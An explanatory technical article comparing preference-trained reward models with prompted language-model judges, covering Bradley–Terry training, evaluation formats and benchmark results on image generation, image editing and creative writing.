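# Why preference-trained reward models can generalise poorly to specific generation tasks compared with prompted judges

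## How preference-trained reward models and prompted judges score an output

A reward model scores an output, such as an answer, a story or an image, for a given prompt. Developers usually train it on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two outputs, one of which people marked as better. A prompted judge does the same job without that training. It is a general-purpose language model, or a vision-language model if the outputs include images, that is given a written description of the task and asked to evaluate the output. Developers use both to pick the best of several outputs, compare AI systems and provide the training signal for new ones. Reward models tend to do well on material that resembles their training data, but on some generation tasks they agree with people less often than a prompted judge does. The reasons are hard to identify, partly because the two kinds of evaluator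 usually differ in several ways at once.

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) measures how often automatic evaluators agree with people, using 1,000 preference pairs for each of four tasks. One of the image-editing pairs involves a backpack in anime style. Gemini 2.0 Flash Image made both edits. According to the paper's supplement (2026), people preferred edit B because it followed the instruction better and its backpack was more "anime-styled".

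*EditReward* (2025) describes a reward model for this task, built on a vision-language model and trained on more than 200,000 preference pairs. The edits came from seven generators, and trained annotators labelled the pairs. In the backpack example, a model of this kind would compute a score for edit A and another for edit B, and the edit with the higher score would win. It gives no reasons for its scores, and it doesn't need a description of a good edit, because anything it has learned about good edits came from its training pairs.

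The prompted judges that Hu and colleagues tested receive both edits at once, along with the instruction, the source image and a long prompt. For editing, the prompt lists four criteria: faithfulness to the instruction, preservation of the source image, overall image quality, and the quality of any text in the picture. The judge writes its reasoning under each criterion, then gives a score from 1 (B significantly better) to 6 (A significantly better), a verdict of A or B, and a confidence between 0 and 1. The prompt's wording is very close to the rubric that the human annotators used. This gives the judge an advantage, because it must predict the annotators' choices and the prompt describes what they were looking for.

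The two methods have separate histories. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) traces reward models for text to metrics that counted the words a generated text shared with a reference text. Researchers used these metrics as training rewards and got clumsy text with high scores. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model against a learned model of human preferences, began in 2017 with games and robotics and had reached text summarisation by 2020. Prompted judges became common from 2023, once general models were good enough to follow evaluation instructions. Gehrmann finds that work on reward models and work on evaluation metrics rarely cite each other, which helps explain why the same method often goes by two names.

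### Building a scalar reward model

The most common type of reward model is scalar, meaning it outputs a single number. Building one starts with people comparing outputs. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows why with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from GPT-4o. The task has no answer key, but a reader can still choose between the poems, and Lambert notes that telling a better answer from a worse one is far easier than writing a good one.

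Annotators see a prompt with two outputs and mark the one they prefer. Many interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, but most developers keep only which output was chosen and which was rejected. Meta's Llama 2 team used the strength as a margin in training, but the Llama 3 team dropped the margin after the gains shrank. The label is relative, so a chosen output can be wrong if the other one was worse. Some teams have annotators rank a longer list and then split the ranking into pairs. OpenAI's InstructGPT project used four to nine outputs per prompt, and nine outputs give 36 pairs. Those pairs overlap heavily, so the team weighted them as one group per prompt to keep the reward model from overfitting.

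Developers next replace the language model's output layer. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token it computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the text up to that point. The original output layer turns the last hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine the next token. The new layer is much smaller and has a single output. The model processes the prompt and finished answer together, and the new layer turns the hidden state at the final token into one number, the reward r.

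At first that number is meaningless. Training gives it meaning through the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 account of paired comparisons which assumes that the chance of preferring one item over another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss for one pair, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the choice people actually made:

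loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected answer 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the preference probability is σ(0.8) = 0.69 and the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37. If the annotators had preferred the other answer, the probability of their choice would be only 0.31 and the loss would be 1.17. Each training step adjusts the model's weights to raise the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected answer's. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the score difference equals the probability that the model gave to the rejected answer, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. For a pair that the model already orders correctly by four points, it is under 0.02. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model still orders wrongly or scores almost equally. Developers usually make a single pass through the data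 because further passes tend to cause overfitting.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give exactly the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4, which is one way the loss leaves rewards undetermined. The loss also doesn't specify a criterion for judging outputs. Annotators may have had accuracy or charm in mind, but the loss records only which output won, and scoring by any feature that separates winners from losers in the training pairs will reduce it. The training data therefore determines a reward model's evaluation criteria, as *JudgeStealer* (2026) states.

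### Prompting a judge

A prompted judge is a language model that can evaluate outputs without an added layer or further training. Its prompt contains instructions, the original task, one or more outputs, and usually some criteria. The model may reason in writing before giving a verdict in a fixed format that a program can parse.

Lambert reproduces an influential prompt of this type, from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. It instructs the model to act as an impartial judge of two answers, weighing their helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail without being influenced by their order or length. The model must give a short explanation and then decide whether A is better, B is better, or they tie. A developer who wants to judge product descriptions instead of chat answers can rewrite the criteria in a few minutes, whereas a scalar reward model would need new preference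 pairs.

That flexibility has drawbacks. *JudgeStealer* points out that a prompted judge's output can change with the wording of the prompt, the order of the responses and the randomness of text generation. Developers often set the sampling temperature to zero to control the randomness. Order is harder to deal with because many models favour whichever answer comes first, and instructing them not to does not reliably fix this. The usual remedy is to judge every pair twice, swapping the order the second time. A scalar reward model cannot have this problem because it scores each output separately.

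*Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) applies both methods to predicting which of two websites people will prefer, given the source code and a record of an interaction with each site. It argues that an off-the-shelf judge brings a frontier model's abilities to the task without data collection or training. A reward model, it argues, can be more accurate and cheaper to run, but only if there is enough in-domain training data.

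### Scoring one output, comparing two, ranking a list

An evaluator can rate one output by itself (pointwise scoring), pick the better of two, sometimes with ties allowed (pairwise comparison), or put a whole set in order (listwise ranking).

A scalar reward model works pointwise, scoring each output separately. Subtracting two scores gives a pairwise comparison, and sorting the scores gives a ranking. These rankings are always consistent, so if A outscores B and B outscores C, then A outscores C. A prompted judge can be asked to score, compare or rank outputs directly, but its pairwise verdicts can be inconsistent. It may pick A over B, B over C, and then C over A. To find the best of eight candidates, a scalar reward model computes eight scores. Hu and colleagues used knockout tournaments with their prompted judges, which take seven comparisons for eight candidates, or fourteen if each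 pair is judged in both orders. Comparing every pair once would take 28.

Testing a reward model on pairs of outputs matches its training if it was trained on pairs, even though it scores each output separately. A prompted judge may perform quite differently when it rates each output from 1 to 10 than when it sees both outputs together, so its accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the format and the prompt.

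### Generative and implicit reward models

A generative reward model is a language model that is trained on preference pairs, like other preference-trained reward models, but gives its verdict as text, like a prompted judge. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) trained one version to output only the token that names the better answer, and another to write out its reasoning first.

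One of their examples shows what the training can change. A user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. Answer A gives a dolphin and a shark, while answer B lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The untrained judge described B's list as more comprehensive. A trained version chose A, noting that the user had asked for two species and B gave three. Lambert's chapter also counts ordinary prompted judges as generative reward modelling, but limiting the term to trained judges is more useful for comparisons because it keeps trained and untrained judges apart.

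Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a text generator on preference pairs without first building a separate reward model. The trained generator can then be used as an implicit reward model. Its reward for an answer is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability after training to its probability before. An answer that training made more likely therefore gets a high reward. Researchers can test these rewards on preference pairs as they would any others.

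### Measuring agreement with people

Most comparisons report pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the evaluator picks the output that people preferred. Random guessing scores 50%. Hu and colleagues count the two orderings of each pair as separate trials, so a prompted judge that always picked the first answer would also score 50%. Each test item in *Omni-Reward* (2025) consists of a prompt, two responses, a stated criterion, and the response preferred under that criterion. A harder version also allows a tie as the correct answer, which lowers the score expected from guessing.

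Accuracy depends heavily on which pairs go into the test. For the three generation tasks in their benchmark, Hu and colleagues discarded pairs on which annotators disagreed widely or had no clear preference, and kept about half. Annotators agree with one another on 95.6% of the remaining pairs, partly because of this filter. Hu and colleagues also removed easy pairs, those on which at least 90% of the votes from nine prompted judges went the same way. In a check on about 400 pairs, the combined verdict of the nine judges matched people on 88.3% of the easy pairs and 73.5% of the rest. Scores from different benchmarks therefore cannot be compared directly, and evaluators can be ranked only if they are tested on the same pairs.

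Best-of-N is a more practical test. A generator produces N outputs for one prompt, the evaluator ranks them, and the top one is kept. The generator does not change. Because only the top-ranked output is used, an evaluator with good average accuracy can still do badly if it occasionally gives a poor output a very high score.

Researchers also separate in-distribution tests, which resemble the training data, from out-of-distribution tests, whose prompts, outputs or criteria differ from those in the training data. Mahan and colleagues trained evaluators on UltraFeedback, a set of 61,000 general instruction-following pairs. They used held-out UltraFeedback pairs as the in-distribution test and RewardBench, a benchmark with sections on chat, harder chat, reasoning and safety, as the out-of-distribution test. Outputs can be out of distribution even when the prompts are not. Hu and colleagues suggest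 that some image reward models lose accuracy because they were trained on images from older generators and now score images from much better ones. The distinction is less clear for prompted judges, because they have no task-specific preference set to serve as a reference point and their developers seldom disclose the pretraining data.

### What differs when the two are compared

Published studies usually compare a finished reward model with a finished general model. In the text-to-image part of their benchmark, Hu and colleagues report 58.6% accuracy for PickScore, a reward model from 2023, and 70.5% for GPT-5 as a prompted judge. The two evaluators have very little in common, so the twelve-point gap cannot simply be attributed to prompting or preference training.

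| | PickScore | GPT-5 as a prompted judge |
|---|---|---|
| Preference training | On human choices between images | None for this purpose |
| Form of output | A score for each image | Written reasoning, a score and a verdict |
| Criteria supplied at test time | None beyond the image prompt | Seven, in writing |
| Base model | CLIP (2021), which matches images with captions | GPT-5 (2025), a far larger general model |

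General chat models also go through preference training to make them better assistants, so "none for this purpose" in the first row does not mean that GPT-5 never learned from human preferences.

These factors can vary independently. Developers can put a scalar output layer on a large, recent model, train a judge on preference pairs and still have it answer in text, or give a reward model a written criterion. To find out why reward models fall behind on a task, researchers have to change one factor while holding the others fixed. A gap like the one between PickScore and GPT-5 shows which evaluator to use for those images, but not whether the training data, the training objective or the age and size of CLIP caused it.

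## Benchmark comparisons on image generation and editing

PickScore trails GPT-5 by twelve points on Multimodal RewardBench 2, one of several such gaps on the benchmark. Hu and colleagues took most of their prompts from the test splits of existing image benchmarks and generated several responses to each with recent systems. The text-to-image systems include Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX, GPT-Image-1 and Imagen 4. For the generation tasks, three professional annotators compared each pair of outputs without knowing which systems had made them, and the majority vote became the label.

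### Text-to-image accuracies

| Evaluator | Preference-trained for this purpose | Base model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Yes | BLIP | 54.0 |
| HPSv2 | Yes | CLIP | 54.7 |
| PickScore | Yes | CLIP | 58.6 |
| UnifiedReward | Yes | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.8 |
| HPSv3 | Yes | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (disputed) | 60.2 |
| VQAScore | No | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.3 |
| Prompted judge | No | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.4 |
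| Prompted judge | No | GPT-4o | 60.3 |
| Prompted judge | No | Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 |
| Prompted judge | No | GPT-5 | 70.5 |
| Prompted judge | No | Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 |

All five reward models score below Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model that was not trained for the task. However, the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B suggest that preference training helps. As a prompted judge, this model does no better than chance, while UnifiedReward, which was trained from it on preference data, scores 59.8%. HPSv3 scores slightly higher. Hu and colleagues list the same base model for HPSv3, but *HPSv3++* (2026), the paper on its successor, names the older Qwen2-VL-7B.

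The reward models therefore trail only larger or newer models. HPSv3 matches GPT-4o, which many image benchmarks have used as their evaluator. Gemini 3 Pro scores 74.4%, about 14 points above GPT-4o. General models may not have improved since, as *RubricRM* (2026) lists the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro at the same score.

VQAScore suggests that preference training may not account for all of the ten-point gain. It also uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without any preference training, but computes a score for each image from the model's output probabilities instead of asking for a written comparison. It reaches 58.3%, within two points of HPSv3. The 7B model's output probabilities evidently contain more information about the images than its written verdicts do. Order bias could be one reason, since both orders of each pair count towards the score.

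A stronger judge does clearly better when it compares the images side by side. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on the same benchmark and got 70.8% when it compared two images, but at best 62.1% when it scored each image separately. The lower figure is only about two points above HPSv3's, so scalar reward models may trail the best judges partly because they score each image separately.

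A reward model built on a small base model can still score well. *RationalRewards* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained to write out its reasoning. It outscored all the open scalar reward models in the comparison and came close to GPT-5. A version built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B also beat the earlier scalar models.

### Image editing

EditReward is the exception among the trained models. Its training covered only edits of a single source image, so Hu and colleagues compared it with the prompted judges on that part of the benchmark, which has 822 pairs. It scored 67.2%, against 66.4% for Qwen3-VL-32B and 57.8% for its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The lead over Qwen3-VL-32B is about seven pairs and is best read as a tie. GPT-5 was well ahead at 74.3%.

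*EditReward* reports the opposite result against GPT-5. On GenAI-Bench, an earlier benchmark whose labels include ties, its reward model built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 64.0%, compared with 59.6% for GPT-5 and 40.5% for the untrained base. So a reward model with the same base and training recipe can be four points ahead of GPT-5 on one set of edits and seven points behind on another. On EditReward's own, harder benchmark, the best version and GPT-5 were less than a point apart.

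Preference training improved the judging of visual reasoning much less. On text-only answers, UnifiedReward scored 55.1%, compared with 53.7% for its base model and 83.8% for GPT-5. Judging whether a chain of reasoning is correct probably depends more on being able to solve the problem, which a 7B model is unlikely to learn from preference pairs.

### How the filter changes the scores

Nine prompted judges filtered out the easy pairs: GPT-5, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, three sizes of Gemma 3, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Each judge voted once in each order, so the 90% threshold for removing a pair required agreement in at least 17 of 18 votes. A single judge could therefore keep a pair in the benchmark by disagreeing with the other eight in both orders.

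The filter works against the judges on the panel. Suppose eight of them correctly prefer image A while Qwen2.5-VL-7B picks B both times. The pair stays in the test and counts as a mistake for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. If it had picked A, the filter would have removed the pair as too easy, and its correct answer would not have counted. The same rule applies to GPT-5, but a weak judge makes more of these lone mistakes. Qwen3-VL-32B, Gemini 3 Pro and all the reward models were not on the panel, so the filter removed their mistakes on easy pairs along with their correct answers.

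If we assume, for illustration, that 30 of every 100 pairs were easy, each panel member must have been right on about 26 of them, because the panel's consensus matched people on about 88% of easy pairs. Putting those pairs back would raise Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 50.4% to about 62%, and GPT-5 from 70.5% to about 76%. If HPSv3 judged 75% of the easy pairs correctly, it would rise from 60.2% to about 65%. Its lead over Qwen2.5-VL-7B would shrink from ten points to three, while GPT-5 would still be about eleven points ahead of HPSv3. If HPSv3 matched the panel on easy pairs, both gaps would be about seven points.

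The filter probably exaggerates what preference training adds to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but it doesn't account for the deficit against GPT-5. It may also have widened Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5. The comparison between HPSv3 and Qwen3-VL-32B is fairer because neither was on the panel. Their scores differ by 3.9 points, and with 1,000 pairs, each score has a sampling margin of about ±3 points.

### Errors and usefulness of the prompted judges

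Even the best prompted judges agree with people less often when both outputs come from the same system, as they do in 57.4% of the benchmark's pairs. On text-to-image pairs, GPT-5 agreed with people 75.6% of the time when the images came from different generators and 66.8% when they came from the same one. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the figures were 71.0% and 59.1%. Images from different generators often differ in overall quality, which makes the choice easier, whereas two images from one generator may differ only in a detail.

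The judges also favour answers that contain images. Hu and colleagues found this in the visual reasoning task, where some pairs compare a text-only answer with one that has both text and images. GPT-5 agreed with the annotators on 88.2% of these pairs when the better answer had images, but on only 38.9% when it was text-only. Gemini 3 Pro's gap was smaller, at 17.9 points. This bias can't affect the text-to-image scores, because both outputs are images, but it shows that a prompted judge can rely on a shortcut without being trained on preference pairs for the task.

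Higher benchmark accuracy seems to make a prompted judge more useful. Hu and colleagues had seven prompted judges choose the best of eight outputs on four other benchmarks, using two generators for each benchmark. The Pearson correlation between the judges' accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2 and the quality of the outputs they chose was above 0.8 for every task and generator. FLUX's score on a benchmark of compositional prompts rose from 73% to 79% when GPT-5 chose among its outputs. The experiment included no preference-trained reward models, so it doesn't show whether a reward model with 60% accuracy would choose as well as a prompted judge with the same accuracy.

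### Are the reward models out of date?

Hu and colleagues plausibly attribute the deficit to several reward models having learned from images of the Stable Diffusion 2.1 era. If the losing images in the training data had obvious faults, such as mangled hands, a reward model could do well by detecting those faults, but it would have little basis for comparing images once generators stopped making them.

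The benchmark doesn't test this directly. A direct test would score the same reward model on old and new images for the same prompts. Newer reward models score higher in the table, which is consistent with the explanation, but their base models also improved over the same period.

*Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) comes closer to testing generalisation. A model trained on the older ImageReward data gave the maximum score to nearly all images from a modern set, which included Flux Pro and DALL·E 3, so it could not distinguish good images from better ones. However, it had learned to predict absolute ratings, which have a maximum. A Bradley–Terry reward model's scores have no maximum, so it wouldn't fail in quite this way.

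*HPSv3++* measures how much HPSv3's scores vary across several images for one prompt. The standard deviation was 3.53 for images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which HPSv3's training data covered, and 2.79 for the newer Qwen-Image, which it didn't cover. After further training on Qwen-Image pairs, the standard deviation doubled to 5.63 on Qwen-Image and hardly changed on the older generator. *HPSv3++* interprets a wide spread as a sign that the reward model is familiar with the generator. But images from a better generator may be closer in quality, in which case even a perfect evaluator would give them closer scores.

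Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data gives a clearer picture. *HPSv3++* puts HPSv3 at 76.9% on the test data released with it, and *AutoRubric-T2I* gives a figure for Gemini 3 Flash on HPSv3's test data:

| | HPSv3's own test data | Multimodal RewardBench 2, text-to-image |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 76.9% | 60.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 65.6% | 70.8% |

On data similar to its training data, the reward model beats Gemini 3 Flash by eleven points, and it loses by about the same margin on the other benchmark. The results come from separate papers, which may not have used exactly the same pairs, but a reversal this large is hard to explain by capability alone, because a better evaluator should win on both.

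The reversal is stronger evidence for poor coverage in general than for old generators as the specific cause, because the two test sets also differ in their prompts, annotators, filtering and how they pair images. *HPSv3++* notes that many preference datasets pair images from different generators, whereas in most Multimodal RewardBench 2 pairs both images come from the same generator. A reward model could have learned to tell strong generators from weak ones and still be poor at choosing between two images from the same generator.

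Newer training data may not be enough to make a preference-trained reward model generalise well. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses a scalar reward model built on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6-27B. It was trained on about 5 million votes from Arena, a site where users compare models blind. The votes cover more than 100 generators and run to June 2026, so neither old images nor a small base model should limit it. Ban and colleagues still describe preference rewards as "largely blind" to details that seldom decide a vote, such as whether every requested object is present, and they add a prompted checklist to catch them. Their evidence comes from training generators against the reward, and comparing pairwise accuracy would be a more direct test.

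### Earlier comparisons with weaker judges

Older benchmarks are kinder to reward models. Chen, Du and colleagues (2024), in *MJ-Bench*, assembled pairs in which one image was better for a checkable reason. For alignment, meaning the match between image and prompt, they selected pairs from public datasets. For image quality, they distorted faces and limbs or blurred the picture. Many of their safety pairs set a harmful image against a version with the harmful part covered up. The following averages, calculated from their results, leave out ties:

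| | Alignment | Image quality | Safety | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three preference-trained models (PickScore, HPSv2.1, ImageReward) | 66.5 | 88.3 | 40.7 | 42.3 |
| Eleven open vision-language judges | 54.3 | 59.5 | 50.3 | 56.4 |
| Four proprietary judges (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Ultra, Claude 3 Opus) | 63.6 | 90.6 | 92.9 | 64.5 |

The preference-trained models easily beat the open judges on alignment and image quality, and slightly beat the proprietary ones on alignment. On safety they did worse than chance, scoring the harmful image higher more often than not. Chen and colleagues gave the prompted judges a separate rubric for each category, whereas the scoring models received only the image and its text. PickScore's input did not indicate that safety was the criterion, so its failure there looks more like objective mismatch than an inability to detect what was in the image.

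The open judges' advantage on safety and bias is weaker evidence of good judgement than it appears. They performed at chance on safety. The bias test uses images of people of different ages, races and genders in the same occupation, and a judge passes if it scores them almost equally, so a judge that gave every image the same score would get a perfect result. LLaVA-1.5-7B had the best bias result, 83.7%, but performed close to chance on alignment and image quality.

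Ties also affect the proprietary judges' scores. GPT-4o made no mistakes on the safety pairs where it chose a winner, but it scored only 35.3% when ties counted as errors, slightly less than PickScore. The order of the images affected some open judges even more. InternVL-Chat 1.5 scored 75.8% on alignment when the better image came first and 34.8% when it came second.

Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on feedback from six evaluators and had people rank the resulting images. The copy trained with HPSv2.1 ranked best on alignment and worst on safety, consistent with the evaluators' accuracies. The later conference version (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2025) added two categories and reached the same conclusion about scoring models and open judges.

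*What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2026) compared reward models with prompted judges on images from 14 open generators, with similarly mixed results. PickScore's overall ratings correlated at 0.50 with people's, against 0.46 for GPT-4o, although GPT-4o was slightly ahead on a second measure of agreement. HPSv2 and ImageReward beat GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash on both measures. Only the prompted judges could rate anatomy, style or composition separately.

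These results are more consistent with Multimodal RewardBench 2 than they first appear. PickScore is within two points of GPT-4o there as well, and most of the reward models' current deficit arose when stronger general models arrived. HPSv2 did fall relative to GPT-4o, however. Version 2.1 was nearly eight points ahead on MJ-Bench's alignment pairs, while HPSv2 is almost six points behind on the newer benchmark. Older test images may have helped it on MJ-Bench, but the two comparisons also measure different things, since the MJ-Bench pairs test only alignment and Multimodal RewardBench 2 tests overall preference.

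### A trained judge that beats GPT-5.1

In *GEditBench v2*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained PVC-Judge to compare pairs of edits for visual consistency, meaning how well an edit preserves everything the instruction didn't ask to change. On 3,506 pairs labelled by experts, it averaged 81.8% across 21 kinds of edit, against 76.9% for GPT-5.1 and 73.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B, the model it was trained from. It beat GPT-5.1 on 17 of the 21 kinds. Gemini 3 Pro did better than both PVC-Judge and GPT-5.1, at 87.1%.

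PVC-Judge, though, learned from automatically labelled preferences rather than human ones. For edits to a particular object or person, automatic measures of image similarity determined the winner of each training pair. For changes to the whole picture, such as a new style, Gemini 3 Pro picked the winner, so PVC-Judge was partly trained to copy a stronger judge. The seven editing models that produced its training images also produced most of the test images, so much of the test resembled its training data.

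Some of what PVC-Judge learned carried over to kinds of edit it had not been trained on. Jiang and colleagues had no usable training pairs for four of the 21 kinds: changing how objects relate to each other, translating text in an image, editing charts, and turning line drawings into pictures. PVC-Judge improved on its base model by an average of 7.5 points on these four and 9.0 on the other 17, though four categories are too few to give the difference much weight.

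EditReward averaged 67.4% on the same pairs, below the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B. Jiang and colleagues chose pairs in which one edit was more consistent and at least as good in every other respect, so an evaluator that had learned overall preference might find little besides consistency to tell them apart. However, EditReward scored 78.3% on the consistency pairs of an earlier editing benchmark, six points above Qwen3-VL-8B and level with GPT-5.1.

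## Benchmark comparisons on creative writing, translation and summaries

Reward models do better than prompted judges on some text benchmarks and worse on others. General-purpose reward models are much worse than prompted judges at picking the best of four stories, but one of them matches a far larger judge when the prompt makes the desired style clear. On Reddit stories, a reward model trained on such stories beats every prompted judge tested. Much of the variation comes from the reward models' training data and how researchers prompted the judges.

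### Creative writing without training for the task

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a benchmark designed to test taste in writing separately from the ability to spot mistakes. It has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese preference pairs covering 51 kinds of writing, from eulogies to role-play. Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every prompt. An automatic filter discarded the roughly 15% of responses that had serious grammatical errors, contained factual inconsistencies or ignored the prompt, and trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3. A 3 means the text is creative enough to publish, and a 1 means it is correct but formulaic, for example because every paragraph starts with a subheading. Two responses became a pair if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better one, the scores were at least a point apart,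 and the lengths were not too different.

The preferred and rejected responses are only loosely matched in length. In English, the standard deviation of length is about 1,802 for preferred responses and 593 for rejected ones, so some preferred responses must be much longer or shorter than the rejected responses they are paired with.

Ying and colleagues report that four scalar reward models averaged 52.7% across the two languages and 14 prompted judges averaged 53.9%, while the best generative reward model reached 81.8% in English. Some of the individual accuracies are:

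| Evaluator | Type | English (%) | Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative reward model | 81.8 | 73.3 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative reward model | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative reward model | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar reward model | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar reward model | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar reward model | 46.8 | 51.2 |
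| AceMath-7B-RM | Scalar reward model | 46.8 | 53.5 |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | Prompted judge | 68.7 | 62.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted judge | 65.7 | 62.7 |
| Claude 4 Opus | Prompted judge | 61.0 | 56.0 |
| OpenAI o3 | Prompted judge | 48.1 | 42.0 |

Ying and colleagues' description of the scalar models and prompted judges as "statistically indistinguishable from random chance" is wrong for several of them. On 1,200 pairs, an evaluator that guessed would score between about 47% and 53% in 95% of tests. RM-Mistral-7B scored 62.6%, far above that range, as did the three best judges. The averages are close to 50% because they mix good evaluators with bad ones. In Chinese, OpenAI's o3 scored well below the range for guessing, so it tended to pick the text that people liked less.

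The scalar average has two further problems. AceMath-7B-RM was built to score solutions to mathematics problems, so its result is weak evidence of how ordinary reward models handle fiction. Its English scores also match those of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B to one decimal place in seven of the eight genres and on average. Two unrelated models would almost never match this closely, so one of the rows is probably a copying error. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives the same numbers for the Skywork model, but they may have been copied. The two scalar models whose English rows are not in doubt average 57.9%, against 55.5% for the prompted judges, but two models are too few to show that either type is better.

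The results don't support Ying and colleagues' argument that judging creative writing requires written reasoning, which they base on the generative models' much higher scores. All three RM-R1 models write out their reasoning, yet they average 67.0% in English, and the 14B version does no better than RM-Mistral-7B, which writes no reasoning. Reasoning didn't reliably help the prompted judges either, since o3 was among the worst. Something other than the written format must account for much of the impressive 81.8% that one model scored. That figure also needs checking, because the discussion in *Beyond Correctness* puts the top reward model across both languages at only 62.5%.

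The large differences in accuracy between genres are weak evidence because some genres appear to have few pairs. Ying and colleagues highlight AceMath's 18.2% on Chinese poetry, but the percentages in that column imply that there were only 11 pairs, of which AceMath got two right. Random guessing would produce a score that low about 3% of the time. English scriptwriting, where 13 of the 14 judges scored below 50%, seems to have only 23 pairs. The judges appear to share a preference in scripts that the annotators did not have, but a few unusual pairs could produce the same result.

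Newer judges have not improved on these scores. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested several on a sample of 526 texts from WritingPreferenceBench, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-5.2 scored 52.7%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 58.4% and GLM-5.1 59.1%. The much smaller Qwen3-32B scored higher, at 63.9% with its reasoning mode on. A written rubric raised GPT-5.2 to 57.2% but made almost no difference to the other three. Because the sample is small, each score could be off by about six points. Still, the results are very different from those in image generation, where newer general models scored well above the reward models.

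### Picking the best of four stories

Prompted judges have a much clearer advantage on StoryRMB, a benchmark that Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) introduce in *StoryAlign*. Each of its 1,133 items has a premise and four stories, and the evaluator must pick the best story, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Evaluator | Type | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Prompted judge | 66.3 |
| Grok 3 | Prompted judge | 62.4 |
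| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted judge | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Prompted judge | 53.5 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Scalar reward model | 49.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar reward model | 32.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar reward model | 31.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompted judge | 24.3 |
| WQRM | Reward model for writing quality | 24.0 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | Scalar reward model | 14.9 |

Even the small Qwen3-8B beats all eight existing reward models that Xia and colleagues tested. QRM does worse than guessing, so it tends to favour the stories that the benchmark rates lower. WQRM also loses to Qwen3-8B, although its developers trained it specifically to judge writing.

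The labelling method probably favours the prompted judges. Four language models scored the AI-written stories, and if their rankings broadly agreed, a majority vote determined the order and people then checked it. People ranked the stories themselves only when the models strongly disagreed. Someone checking a plausible ranking may accept it even if they would have ranked the stories differently on their own, so the labels may lean towards stories that language models score highly. GPT-4o wasn't one of the four scoring models, but it wrote some of the stories.

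This may explain part of the gap between GPT-4o and ArmoRM, but 17 points is a lot. Skywork's Llama-based reward model scores seven points above Llama 3.1 8B, the model it was built from, which performs no better than chance as a prompted judge. The gap therefore doesn't show that preference training made the reward models worse. On images, preference training similarly improved Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a weak judge, but not enough to match stronger general models.

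### Reward models trained on stories

Reward models do much better when they are trained on the kind of writing they judge. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) used stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post short fiction in response to a prompt and readers upvote it. They trained reward models on 43,827 pairs of stories posted before 2023 and tested them on 2,480 pairs of newer ones.

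The best scalar model, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, agreed with the votes on 78% of the test pairs. A generative model trained to answer only "A" or "B" did about as well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best of ten prompted judges at 73.1%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 71.0% and GPT-4.1 at 70.2%. Llama 3.1 8B reached 58.1% as a prompted judge, so training on Reddit pairs raised agreement by about 20 points for a model of that size.

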